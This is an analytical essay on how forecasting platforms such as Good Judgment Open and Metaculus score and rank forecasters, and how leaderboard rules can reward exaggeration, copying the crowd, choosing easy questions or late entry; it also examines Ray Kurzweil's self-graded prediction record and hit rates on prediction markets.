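Sempere and Lawsen prove in their Theorem 5 that the resulting score is not proper. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, and the question resolves as No after a year. A forecaster says *p* for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards, if the question is still open. A Yes gives a score of (1 − *p*)², because the two weeks were the whole life of the question. A No gives (2/52)*p*², because the first two weeks were only a small part of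 the year and the rest of the forecasts were perfect. The expected score is

0.1(1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52)*p*².

The expected score is lowest where 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.0346*p*, which gives *p* = 0.1 / 0.1346, or about 74%. An honest forecaster who says 10% expects a score of 0.081, while one who says 74% expects 0.026. Subtracting the crowd's score makes no difference, because a forecaster can't change the crowd's score. The plain daily average has the same flaw, because it also divides by the number of days that actually passed.

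The distortion grows as the early period in which the event can happen gets shorter. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and no chance after that, the best report on the first day is about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86%, apparently because they entered the 1% into their formula as 1.) If an event has a 60% chance of happening by the middle of a question's scheduled life and no chance after that, the best report is 75%, which has an expected score of 0.15, compared with 0.168 for reporting 60%.

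Sempere and Lawsen cite a Good Judgment Open question as possible evidence that this happens in practice. It asked whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021. They find the early crowd forecasts far too high, though they don't think anyone exaggerated deliberately. But one question is weak evidence. Protesters in Bangkok were demanding his resignation when the question opened, about six months before the deadline, so forecasters may simply have overestimated the protesters' chances.

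Measuring coverage against a question's scheduled lifetime fixes this. If a question ends after 10% of its scheduled time, each forecaster's score counts for 10%. In the two-week example, the expected score becomes (2/52) × [0.1(1 − *p*)² + 0.9*p*²], which is lowest when *p* is 10%, the forecaster's honest estimate. This score is proper because it works like a separate question for each day, with every day weighted equally however the question ends. The drawback is that forecasters get fewer points from questions that end early. Metaculus already scores this way, and new users complain about the small rewards often enough that the site added an explanation.

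Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem from an unpublished paper, *Proper scoring of contingent stopping questions*. The company had raised the problem with IARPA during the original tournament, but other participants voted against correcting it. It also said that the in-house platform its superforecasters use has a proper scoring rule.

This reply shows that the company had not overlooked the flaw, but also that the tournament used a flawed score. The project won partly by extremizing, or pushing the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. Under the flawed score, this can improve the result even when the original forecast was right. For example, a correct forecast of 60% can score worse than a report of 75%. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect on the project's findings was small. By the company's account, the median superforecaster forecast was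 35% to 72% more accurate than any rival team's, so the project would still have won without an unfair gain of 10% or 20%.

### Averages and totals of relative scores

A platform with relative scores still has to decide how to combine them across questions. When a forecaster knows the true probability *q* and the median forecast is *m*, their expected advantage over the median, or edge, is (*m* − *q*)². Sempere and Lawsen state in Theorem 3 that forecasters who want the best average edge should answer only the questions on which they expect to beat their usual edge.

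This rules out many questions. A forecaster whose average edge is 0.05 should answer only if the crowd is wrong by more than √0.05, or about 22 percentage points. A perfect answer to the earlier question with a 5% crowd forecast has an edge of only 0.0025. (Sempere and Lawsen give half this figure.) After 20 questions with an edge of 0.05 each, this perfect answer would lower the average edge from 0.05 to 0.048. But it would raise the total from 1 to 1.0025, so a forecaster ranked by total edge has no reason to withhold it.

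Ben Roesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, made this defence in reply to an early version of the criticism, which Sempere and a co-author had written for a forum. Relative scores encourage people to choose questions where they can improve the crowd forecast, which Roesch described as "exactly what we want". Forecasters don't need to be made to answer every question, because a skipped question scores zero, the same as matching the median. He added that accurate forecasts score more when made early, because they collect points on more days.

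Roesch is right about copying as long as the site subtracts the median score, but copying would be profitable if the site subtracted the mean. If one person says 20% and another says 80%, their scores average 0.34 whatever happens. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25, beating that average by 0.09 without knowing anything. Sempere and Lawsen's Theorem 4 proves the general result.

Sempere's counterexample was a question about whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail before October 2020. If the crowd's forecast is 3% and the true probability is close to 0%, correcting the crowd gives an edge of 0.0009. A question on which the crowd is wrong by 20 points offers 0.04, or 44 times as much. When scores are added up, the correction earns something, but a forecaster with limited time will still work on the other question. The difference between 3% and almost zero matters a good deal to people who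 live below the dam. Sempere mentions that some experiments on Foretold, another forecasting platform, dealt with this by multiplying the rewards on important questions.

Roesch agreed that the dam was a good example of imperfect incentives, but said that getting people to forecast at all was a "much, much bigger problem". That seems a reasonable priority for somebody who runs a platform to obtain crowd forecasts, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to identify good forecasters, because a total score rewards time as well as skill. Lewis objects that people who beat the crowd can climb the leaderboard by answering every question and entering as soon as each one opens, neither of which measures good judgement. A forecaster with an edge of 0.01 on 100 questions has the same total as one with an edge of 0.05 on 20.

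The same doubt applies to real leaderboards. The forecasting team Samotsvety reports in *Team achievements* that it won INFER's 2021 season with a relative score of −3.259, against −0.889 for the second-place team. The totals alone don't show how much of this impressive lead came from making better forecasts and how much from making more of them.

### Giving later days more weight

Five years after their note on the formula, the St. Gallen researchers and a colleague proposed a different remedy for late entry in *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025). Their time-weighted Brier score penalizes missed days and gives later errors more weight. A day without a forecast scores 0.25, as if the person had forecast 50%. In the linear version, which they recommend, a question's tenth day has ten times the weight of its first.

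Under this rule, Anna's expected score on the parliamentary question is 0.096 and Ben's is 0.099, so he no longer gains by waiting. In their 2020 note, the researchers proposed giving missed days the worst possible score, which is 1. Under that proposal, people could have avoided most of the penalty by entering an empty forecast of 50% on the first day. Under the newer rule, an empty forecast scores the same as no forecast, so nobody has a reason to submit one.

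Schuler and colleagues defend giving early forecasts so little weight, even though decision-makers need them most. They argue that forecasting usually gets easier with time, so a late error is a clearer sign of poor judgment than an early one, and somebody who is right early and wrong late was probably lucky at first. They add that early forecasts will consistently help decision-makers only when based on real skill.

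The researchers tested the new score in a simulation with 200 forecasters of known ability, who answered ten questions over 90 days. The plain Brier score tracked true ability less closely than any score that accounted for timing, and the linear time-weighted score was among the most consistent. However, the simulation assumed that abler forecasters enter earlier. When the researchers removed the links between ability and behaviour, the time-weighted scores lost their advantage. The result therefore supports the new score only if good forecasters tend to start early. People may start late for reasons unrelated to skill, such as a busy month at work.

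The researchers then applied the scores to all four years of the Good Judgment Project's data, with 414,168 scores for 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions. The plain Brier score correlated only moderately (0.63 to 0.69) with the scores that took account of timing. Those scores correlated very strongly with one another (0.94 to 1.00), including one that simply gave missed days 0.25 and weighted all days equally. Nearly all the practical difference therefore seems to come from penalizing missed days rather than from giving later days more weight.

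The choice of score also affected the project's research findings. Training in probability and working in teams were associated with slightly better plain Brier scores but had no clear relationship with the timing-aware scores, possibly because they improved the forecasts people made without getting them to start sooner. Superforecaster teams had a larger advantage under the new score, with a coefficient of −0.85 compared with about −0.56 under the plain score. Schuler and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer the new score, but the advantage would also grow if superforecasters were just unusually keen and entered early.

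The new time-weighted score still has two weaknesses. It penalizes forecasters for missing days of a question they answered, but not for skipping a question entirely, and forecasters in the data have scores on an average of about 43 of the 498 questions. The researchers adjusted for differences between questions in their statistical analysis, but a website that published plain averages of the score would still reward people for choosing easy questions. Early endings could also be a worse problem than before. If a site counts only the days a question was open, the first two weeks of a question that resolves No after a year get hardly any weight, and the best forecast to report in Sempere and Lawsen's example rises from 74% to about 99%.

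### Leaderboards with few questions

Good Judgment Open groups its questions into sets called challenges, each with its own leaderboard. Lewis complains that a few lucky results can decide these rankings. He writes that the top performers on single questions are invariably overconfident people who forecast 0% or 100% on the day the question opened and happened to be right.

His own rank varied from the top 0.1% in one challenge to about the 60th percentile in another. In the first, his forecasts were closer to the outcome than the crowd's on all of the roughly dozen questions. On many of them he had said about 20% when the crowd said 40%, and none of the events happened. Even if 20% was exactly right, his expected edge on each of those questions was 0.2² = 0.04, but he gained 0.4² − 0.2² = 0.12, three times as much, because the event didn't happen. In the second challenge, he beat the crowd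 on most of the unlikely events but lost heavily on one question of middling probability, which accounted for most of the differences in people's scores.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament of ten yes-or-no questions 10,000 times. One group of skilled forecasters changed their forecast closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. They reached the top five more often than equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly. A group of unskilled forecasters also reached the top five more often than those honest forecasters, through luck. Requiring over 100 predictions from aspiring superforecasters makes such gambles much less rewarding.

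## Metaculus: three attempts at a fair leaderboard

Metaculus uses its leaderboards to select its "Pro Forecasters", so a high rank can lead to professional work, as on Good Judgment Open. The site has changed its main ranking rule twice. It added up points until late 2023, then briefly averaged relative scores, and since 2024 has weighted that average by how long each forecast stood.

### Points that rewarded volume

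If a leaderboard ranks forecasters by total points, they have no reason to skip a question on which they expect to gain points. But they may answer every question, including ones they know nothing about.

How well this paid depended on the formula for Metaculus points. If *N* people had forecast on a yes-or-no question, someone who gave probability *p* to what happened earned points at a rate of

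(45 + 15 log₂(1 + *N*/30)) × log₂(*p*/0.5) + 30 log₂(1 + *N*/30) × *B*.

The first part compares the forecast with a coin flip. In the second part, *B* is the result of an imaginary bet against all the other forecasters and lies between −2 and 2. Metaculus averaged this rate over the question's scheduled life, counting zero for any time before a person's first forecast.

With 30 forecasters, the first part is 60 × log₂(*p*/0.5). If the crowd correctly gives an event a 95% chance, someone who copies that figure on the first day can expect 43 points from this part. If the crowd correctly says 60%, the copier can expect fewer than 2. Someone copying a good crowd could therefore expect to gain points on almost every question, and the most on near-certain ones.

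In *New scoring system* (2016), Metaculus announced that it would reward early and long-standing forecasts rather than "just sneaking in with a prediction at the end". Under this system, last-minute forecasts counted for so little that Metaculus considered basing part of the score on the final forecast. It did later award a 50% bonus when a question closed, but dropped it in May 2022.

Sempere and Lawsen observed in 2021 that a forecaster generally had to be both wrong and confident to lose points on Metaculus. One of them, who was among the site's top 50 forecasters, estimated that a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months by simply copying the community median. They also found that at least one of the top ten forecasters had done worse per question than the crowd, on both yes-or-no and numerical questions. His estimate is only an informed guess, and the finding about the top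 ten may concern a single person, but it does show that someone could reach the top ten without beating the crowd per question.

They thought this did little harm, because few people would enjoy copying for long, and newcomers who start from the median and adjust it slightly may improve the crowd forecast while they learn. But they did see that copying could slow the median's response to news, since someone who copies hundreds of forecasts to collect points is unlikely to update them all, and the stale copies hold the median back.

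### Why copying can beat the crowd

Forecasters can gain by copying the crowd even under a relative score, if the site subtracts the other forecasters' average score. Sempere and Lawsen prove this for the Brier score in their Theorem 4.

Their proof rests on convexity. The Brier score is a curve that bends upwards, so the score at the average forecast is never worse than the average of the separate scores. A little algebra also gives the size of the gain. Call the forecasts *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, their average *p̄* and the outcome *o*, which is 0 or 1. Then

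average of (*pᵢ* − *o*)² = (*p̄* − *o*)² + average of (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)².

The left side is the crowd's average score, and the first term on the right is the copier's score. The last term is the variance of the forecasts, which measures how much people disagree. The copier therefore beats the crowd's average score by the variance, however the question resolves. In the earlier example, with one forecast of 20% and one of 80%, the variance is 0.09. A copier with limited time does better by choosing questions on which people disagree.

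### Separate scores for volume and accuracy

In November 2023 Metaculus replaced its points with two scores and gave each its own leaderboard. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance. On a yes-or-no question it is 100 × (log₂ *p* + 1), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. Metaculus ranks the Baseline leaderboard by the sum of these scores, deliberately keeping the old reward for answering many questions.

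Under this rule Anna, who answers all twenty questions in the first example, narrowly beats Ben, who answers only the easy half. The expected Baseline score is 71 for each question at 95% and 3 for each question at 60%, which gives Anna an expected total of 743 points and Ben 714. If the hard questions take longer to research, Ben would do better to spend the time on ten more easy ones.

The other score, the Peer score, is the average difference between a person's log score and everyone else's, times 100. Suppose three people give an event 80%, 60% and 40%, and it happens. Their log scores are −0.22, −0.51 and −0.92, and their Peer scores are +49, +6 and −55. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero. Like other relative scores, the Peer score removes the advantage of choosing easy questions.

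Tournaments had previously used a different score, the Relative score, which compared each forecast with the median of the others. Few people can beat the median consistently, so most users had negative scores. According to Metaculus, many found this demoralizing and it discouraged them from taking part. The Peer score fixed that by comparing people with one another instead of with their combined forecast. (Metaculus credits Sempere with first suggesting the idea.)

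But this change meant that copying the crowd earned points again. Copying the median had earned a Relative score of exactly zero. A Peer score equals 100 times the logarithm of *p* divided by the geometric mean of the other forecasts, and a geometric mean is never higher than an ordinary average. If the other two forecasters say 20% and 80%, their geometric mean is 40%. Someone who copies the ordinary average of 50% scores 100 × ln(0.5/0.4) = +22, whatever happens. The site's published crowd forecast is a median, but Metaculus acknowledges that the median also has a positive Peer score in most cases.

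Peer scores also depend on who else answers. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a forecaster could open extra accounts and use them to make bad forecasts on the questions she answers. Suppose she and nine others all say 80%, and she enters 0.1% from one false account and 99.9% from another. One of these must be badly wrong, so her Peer score rises from 0 to +59 if the event happens and to +34 if it doesn't. The nine honest forecasters gain as well, so the trick works best on questions that her rivals have skipped. As with standardised scores, she can also gain, though less, by choosing questions that attract beginners.

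### How many questions are enough

Metaculus wanted the second leaderboard to recognise people who research a few questions thoroughly, so it had to rank them by an average. *Scores and medals* (Sylvain, 2023), written on the company's behalf, describes what the designers tried.

Metaculus's designers first ranked forecasters by their average Peer score. The top forecasters had answered fewer than five questions and had been extremely lucky. The designers then required at least 30 questions, and all the leaders had answered between 30 and 40. When they raised or lowered the threshold, the top places went to people who had answered between one and 20 questions more than the new minimum. They also disliked excluding someone entirely for being one question short.

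Chance alone would produce this pattern. Suppose luck typically moves a Peer score on one question by 40 points in either direction. Luck would then typically move a four-question average by 20 points, a 30-question average by about 7 and a 120-question average by less than 4. Among many forecasters of similar skill, the highest average will usually belong to someone who answered few questions. Forecasters can strengthen this effect by choosing when to stop, since anyone who reaches the minimum number of questions with a lucky average is better off answering no more.

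The designers responded by giving anyone who had answered fewer than 40 questions enough imaginary ones, each with a Peer score of zero, to reach 40. The table applies each rule to three invented forecasters who answered each of their questions on the day it opened. The last row shows the rule that replaced this one in 2024.

| | Grace | Henry | Irene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4 | 32 | 120 |
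| Plain average Peer score | +60 | +25 | +22 |
| With a threshold of 30 questions | not ranked | +25 | +22 |
| With zeros added up to 40 questions | +6 | +20 | +22 |
| With a coverage floor of 30 | +8 | +25 | +22 |

With the added zeros, Grace's four good results no longer count for much, and nobody is excluded for missing a threshold by one question. But anyone with 40 or more questions keeps the same average they would have had under a threshold of 40, so Metaculus's claim that the change solved all the problems it had found seems too generous. If Henry had answered 42 questions with the same average, he would still have beaten Irene, and luck would still have influenced his result more than hers.

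The rule also gave forecasters different incentives before and after they reached 40 questions. Below 40, a forecaster gains from any question with a positive expected Peer score, because it replaces a zero. Above 40, the score is an ordinary average, so somebody averaging +20 would lower their score by answering a question where they expect +15, although that forecast would probably help the crowd.

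### Weighting by coverage

Forecasters also had a reason to skip questions they found late. Metaculus counts a Peer score of zero for the time before a person's first forecast, so joining late lowers their score for the question. Metaculus gives the example of somebody who has averaged +20 over 40 questions and finds another halfway through its run. They score +20 for the remaining time, which gives them +10 for the question. Their average falls to 810/41 = 19.8, even though they forecast just as well as before.

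Metaculus acknowledged that ranking people by an average might discourage strategic users from answering some questions, and it suggested two remedies. One was to let users decide, before their first forecast on a question, whether it would count towards their average. They could then have contributed to other questions without risking their average, but the leaderboard would have openly rewarded them for choosing questions where they expected to do best. The other remedy, which Metaculus adopted from 2024, was to weight each question by coverage. Its *Medals FAQ* explains the change by saying that the old average "caused some incentives problems".

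The new ranking score is

total Peer score / total coverage.

A question adds 1 to a forecaster's total coverage if they had a prediction standing throughout, and 0.5 if they joined halfway. The late entrant now scores 810/40.5 = 20, the same as before joining the question. If total coverage is below 30, the site divides by 30 instead. Somebody with 20 fully covered questions and an average of +20 scores 400/30 = 13.3, compared with 10 under the earlier rule. The coverage rule was still in force in June 2026.

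The lower floor helps people who answer fewer questions, but it also lets luck affect the rankings more. In the table, it puts Henry, with 32 questions, back ahead of Irene, with 120. The new rule also still gives forecasters a reason to skip questions on which they have only a small edge. If someone with 600 points and a coverage of 30 scores +15 on another question with full coverage, their average drops from 600/30 = 20 to 615/31 = 19.8.

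Coverage weighting also gives forecasters a new reason to wait. For example, a forecaster might have an edge of +5 in the first half of each of 60 questions, then +35 in the second half because news arrives and many others fail to update. If she forecasts from the start, she averages +20 under either rule. If she enters only after the news, her Peer score on each question is +17.5, which lowers her average under the old rule. The new rule divides her total of 1,050 points by her total coverage of 30, which raises her average to +35.

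Entering late on 60 questions takes patience, and the crowd must be slow to update on most of them. But Metaculus clearly knows that people can profit from stale crowd forecasts. Another of its ideas was to score each forecast at a single early moment, and it listed as an advantage that this would not reward finding stale questions.

### Keeping early successes from counting twice

Metaculus scores each question over its scheduled lifetime, which avoids the flaw that early endings cause on Good Judgment Open. But a leaderboard can still favour optimists if it counts each question as soon as it resolves. Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* gives the example of ten five-year questions, each with an even chance of resolving Yes this week and otherwise certain to resolve No after five years. An optimist says 99% on all of them. A week later, five have resolved, all Yes, and the optimist seems to have an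 almost perfect record. Ignoring time-averaging, the optimist's average log score is −0.01, while an honest forecaster who said 50% has −0.69. After five years, the optimist's average is −2.31 and the honest forecaster's is still −0.69.

Metaculus therefore assigns each question to a leaderboard by its scheduled dates. A five-year question that resolves in its first week still counts toward the five-year leaderboard, where an optimist's failures will eventually be counted along with the successes. The early success can't help the optimist win a one-year medal. The only exception is a question that resolves more than 100 days after its period ends, which moves to a longer period.

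Any method of sorting questions by date works only for people who still care about the ranking when the last questions resolve. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster in the top 1% on Foretell, who commented on a question about whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against Apple, Amazon or Facebook before January 2025. He expected to earn many points if the question resolved Yes, but it could resolve No only years later, when he probably wouldn't care about his forecasts on the site.

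### Tournament prizes

Metaculus had to divide tournament prize money as well as rank forecasters. From 2021 until March 2024, a forecaster's share was proportional to their coverage multiplied by the exponential of their total Relative score. The exponential could turn a small lead in score into a very large lead in prize money. Sylvain writes in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* that a single user won over 90% of the prize pool in some tournaments, which discouraged people who had fallen behind early.

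The current rule adds up each person's Peer scores, counting skipped questions as zero, and squares the total. People with negative totals win nothing, and the others share the pool in proportion to their squared totals. In Sylvain's example, five people compete for $1,000 over 30 questions. The best forecaster averages +40 per question, for a total of 1,200. An equally good one joins halfway through and has 600, and a third averages +10 and has 300. The other two have negative totals. The squares are 1,440,000, 360,000 and 90,000, so the prizes are $762, $190 and $48.

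Under the new rule, halving a forecaster's total score cuts their prize to a quarter, whereas someone who joined halfway under the older rule typically kept about 39%. Good forecasters therefore have a stronger reason to enter early and answer every question, and nobody can protect a high average by skipping some. Because the new rule rewards total score, it also favours people with plenty of free time.

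*New Tournament Scoring*, by Sylvain, explains that the company chose this formula because sharing the money in direct proportion to total scores spread it too thinly. When the designers recalculated past tournaments, the old rule gave the winner an average of 41% of the money and the top ten 61%, while squared Peer scores gave them 21% and 73%.

Metaculus also wanted prizes to stay the same if someone added a question as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Everyone would get a Baseline score of about +100 on it and a Peer score of zero. Suppose two people have Baseline totals of 1,200 and 600. If prizes are proportional to the square of these totals, the first person gets four times as much money as the second, but after five such easy questions the ratio falls to 2.4. Their Peer totals, and prizes based on them, would not change.

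Squaring rewards risk slightly. If the last question adds or subtracts 50 points with equal probability, the expected square of a total *T* rises from *T*² to *T*² + 2,500. That is a gain of 0.25% for someone with 1,000 points, but for someone with zero points, the gamble is the only chance of a prize. In April 2024 Metaculus described the rule as effectively proper for the top quarter of forecasters in a tournament with enough independent questions. It conceded that people near zero might win a little by exaggerating their forecasts, but thought this could safely be ignored.

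As of August 2026 the rule was unchanged, but Metaculus had added two details. Organisers can give questions different weights, and usually do so when several are closely correlated. If a tournament has ten questions about one election, a lucky guess about the winner could otherwise earn ten rewards. Since June 2025 the site has also paid no prize below $50, to save administrative costs, and has shared that money among forecasters with higher scores.

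The minimum also makes copying less profitable. If a sixth person joined Sylvain's five-person tournament, copied the crowd and averaged +5 per question, their share would be about $12, assuming the other totals stayed the same. That is too little for the site to pay out. But if the crowd averaged +15, the copier's share would be about $97. Squaring and the minimum therefore discourage copying only when the crowd is not much better than its members.

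Ranking by total score also rewards answering every question on the day it opens and revising forecasts around the clock, which software can do without tiring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports the standings on 20 August of that summer's Metaculus Cup, one of the site's regular tournaments. An AI system called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of a human forecaster with 621, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville takes this as a sign that AI forecasters are now close to the best human ones. He may well be right, but the standings may partly reflect how constantly software can forecast.

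### Hiding the crowd forecast

The most direct defence against copying is to hide the crowd forecast. Metaculus does this at the start of many questions, usually for two or three days, though in some tournaments for weeks. If a question stays open for 100 days and the crowd forecast is hidden for three, a forecaster can still copy it for the other 97. Under the older tournament rule, organisers could give the hidden period more weight, for example by counting it as half of a question's coverage however short it was, so that anyone who waited to see the crowd forecast lost half their coverage.

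A spot score counts only the forecast standing at one moment, normally just as the site reveals the crowd forecast. This removes the advantage of waiting for news or copying the crowd forecast. It also helps people with good judgment but no time to keep updating. However, forecasters have no reason to update after that moment. Metaculus says it generally averages scores over time because it wants to give readers accurate forecasts throughout a question's life.

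Some contests use this approach for a whole set of questions. For the *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, run with the blog Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus recorded every standing forecast on 17 January and used those forecasts to divide $10,000. Forecasts made after that date affected only the site's own leaderboards. Ben could not have waited for an easier version of a question in this contest, because he and Anna would have had the same deadline.

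But a snapshot doesn't prevent gambling if the prizes depend on rank. Metaculus's 2024 version of the contest also used a January snapshot and added up Peer scores, but it paid fixed prizes to the top five, with $1,000 for first place and $625 for second. Metaculus noted that its other tournaments divided prizes in a way that fits proper scoring rules.

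## Hit rates on self-chosen questions: Ray Kurzweil and prediction markets

Forecasters on Good Judgment Open and Metaculus mostly choose among questions that other people have written. A futurist can write their own predictions and later decide which came true. People often summarize such records as a hit rate, the percentage of predictions that were right. A hit rate doesn't account for how likely each event was, so choosing easy questions improves a forecaster's hit rate at least as much as their average Brier score.

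### Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In January 2010 a blogger listed seven that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 predictions for that year and that 102 were entirely or "essentially" correct, as the science journalist John Rennie recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. By October he counted 147 predictions in the same book. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) rated 115 of these correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

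By "essentially correct" Kurzweil meant that a prediction had not come true yet but probably would within a year or two. He defended this by describing his bet with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass for human in a Turing test by 2029. If one first does so in 2033, Kapor will win the money, but Kurzweil thinks his own view of the future will have been right, because Kapor implies that Kurzweil is off by centuries. That is a sensible way to compare two people's ideas about technology, but using it to grade predictions gave Kurzweil credit in 2010 for events that had not happened, based on his own forecast that they soon would.

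Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised an independent assessment, which he reported in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided the predictions into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false. Each volunteer worked through the statements in a random order, so they couldn't choose which ones to rate. One volunteer rated all 172, and another rated only ten. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, chose which statements to rate, but together they covered all except one.

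| Grader | Predictions | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30% |
| A blogger grading strictly | 59 | 7% |

The volunteers' figures are the shares of their ratings that were "true" or "weakly true". Another 46% and 57% were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided. The 7% comes from a later review of well-known futurists. Its author graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions and gave no credit for near misses. That list covered different books and years, so the 7% isn't directly comparable with the other figures.

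### Easy, vague and overlapping predictions

Easy predictions raise all these hit rates but explain little of the difference between them. Kurzweil gave himself full credit for predicting that portable computers would become much lighter and thinner in ten years. Armstrong's volunteers would have done the same, because his instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil* told them not to penalise triviality and gave "Computers will get faster" as an example of a true prediction. When he repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, volunteers gave the highest accuracy rating to the prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong defends even this one because many people in 1999 expected utopian changes, which illustrates how hard it is to judge in hindsight whether a prediction was obvious.

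Dividing the book into predictions differently explains somewhat more of the gap. If Armstrong's list contained all 147 of Kurzweil's predictions plus 25 false ones, Kurzweil's hit rate would fall from 86% to 74% (127/172). Not counting the 12 "essentially correct" predictions as hits would lower it to 67%. This calculation is rough because the two men probably divided the text in different places, but it suggests that much of the gap between 86% and 42% comes from people judging the same words differently.

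Many of the predictions were worded loosely enough to allow generous grading. Kurzweil had predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct, citing music players worn on sleeves and a jacket with hidden pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he marked that correct by counting cameras and music players as computers. Armstrong told his volunteers to give no benefit of the doubt and to count a prediction as correct only if somebody who believed it in 1999 could have made use of it.

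The volunteers could also have made mistakes. One commenter on the results suspected that they underestimated how widespread the latest technology was. The two groups had nearly the same instructions, but their results differed by 12 percentage points, so the results depended substantially on who was grading.

Overlapping predictions make any total hard to interpret. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. One assessor marked the first half false and the second half true, giving a 50% hit rate to a forecast that was wrong about the only change it predicted. Another commenter pointed out that a forecaster could turn one belief about faster chips into separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and software, which would mostly succeed or fail together. This can also lower the forecaster's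 hit rate, if one wrong assumption makes a whole group of predictions fail.

Kurzweil accused his critics of selection bias, and he had a point. Picking seven failures from over a hundred predictions is as poor a guide to the overall record as picking seven successes. But grading every prediction doesn't solve the problem if the author chose which ones to include. Armstrong concluded that even 30% was much better than chance, since these were not yes-or-no questions. Commenters asked what the chance rate was, and nobody had a good answer. Judging whether 30% or 42% is impressive would require forecasts of the same things that other people made in 1999.

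### Repairing calibration with sure things

Kurzweil gave no probabilities, so nobody can check his calibration. But forecasters who do give probabilities can make their calibration look better by adding easy questions. Suppose an overconfident forecaster gives 80% to twenty events and only twelve happen. The forecaster then gives 80% to twenty more events that are nearly certain, and all of them happen. That makes 32 out of 40, or 80%. The forecaster now looks perfectly calibrated, although the original forecasts are no better.

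The average Brier score improves too. For the first twenty forecasts it is

(12 × 0.04 + 8 × 0.64) / 20 = 0.28,

which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Each added forecast scores 0.04, so the average over all forty is 0.16. A calibrated forecaster would expect just this score on events with an 80% chance, so the average no longer gives any warning. The log score goes from −0.78 to −0.50, which is also what a calibrated forecaster would expect.

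Comparing the forecaster with a crowd reveals the trick. Suppose the crowd gives 60% to each of the first twenty events and 99% to each of the others. Its Brier scores are 0.24 on the first group and 0.0001 on the second, against the forecaster's 0.28 and 0.04. The forecaster is 0.04 worse than the crowd on both groups, so adding the second group doesn't improve the relative score. Under the log score, the forecaster is worse by 0.10 on the first group and 0.21 on the second, so adding the second group makes the relative score worse.

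This way of repairing calibration requires the forecaster to understate their confidence in the sure things. If they honestly said 99%, their average Brier score would be even better, at 0.14, but a calibration chart would still show a frequency of 60% for the events they gave 80%.

### Winning trades without making money

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 97 cents therefore corresponds to a probability of about 97%. Two major exchanges are Kalshi, which a US federal agency regulates, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. Asterisk (2026) puts their trading at billions of dollars a month.

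A trader on either exchange can get an excellent win rate without any forecasting skill. If she buys only contracts that cost 97 cents and have a 97% chance of paying $1, then in a hundred trades she can expect to gain 3 cents 97 times and lose 97 cents three times. Her gains and losses both total $2.91, so she wins 97% of her trades but expects no profit, or a small loss after fees. A trader who pays 10 cents for contracts with a 15% chance of paying $1 loses 85% of the time but expects a 50% return.

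Profit is a better measure than hit rate because it compares the trader's judgement with the market price, much as a relative score compares a forecaster with the crowd. Recent studies of traders have therefore looked at profits. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, the finance researcher Gómez-Cram describes a study of 1.7 million accounts and $13.7 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025. He and his colleagues attribute the prices' accuracy to an informed minority rather than the whole crowd. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that 67% of the traders lost money, and that about 60% of those the researchers classed as merely lucky later started losing.

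More than half of the Polymarket accounts that bet on the 2026 US midterm elections lost money, according to an analysis in CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) attributes Kalshi users' losses partly to trading against professionals.

These figures do not include the losing traders' win rates. A trader who makes twenty trades at 97 cents and wins nineteen of them has a 95% win rate but loses 40 cents overall. A profit can also be misleading if we hear about one trader among a million only because they won, which is probably why so many of the lucky traders did not stay ahead.

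### Accuracy figures for whole markets

People also quote hit rates for the exchanges. A much-repeated figure for Polymarket comes from Alex McCullough, a data specialist. He found the market 94.1% accurate four hours before closing and about 90% accurate a month before, according to ForkLog's *Polymarket’s Prediction Accuracy Rated at 94% by Expert*. Much of the relevant news may already be out four hours before a market closes.

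If accuracy means how often the favourite wins, it also depends heavily on which questions the exchange offers. On a perfectly calibrated market, 70-cent favourites win 70% of the time and 95-cent favourites win 95% of the time, so the overall hit rate equals the average price of the favourites. Such a market would be 50% accurate if it listed only coin flips and 95% accurate if it listed only 95-cent favourites, even though its prices would be equally well calibrated in both cases.

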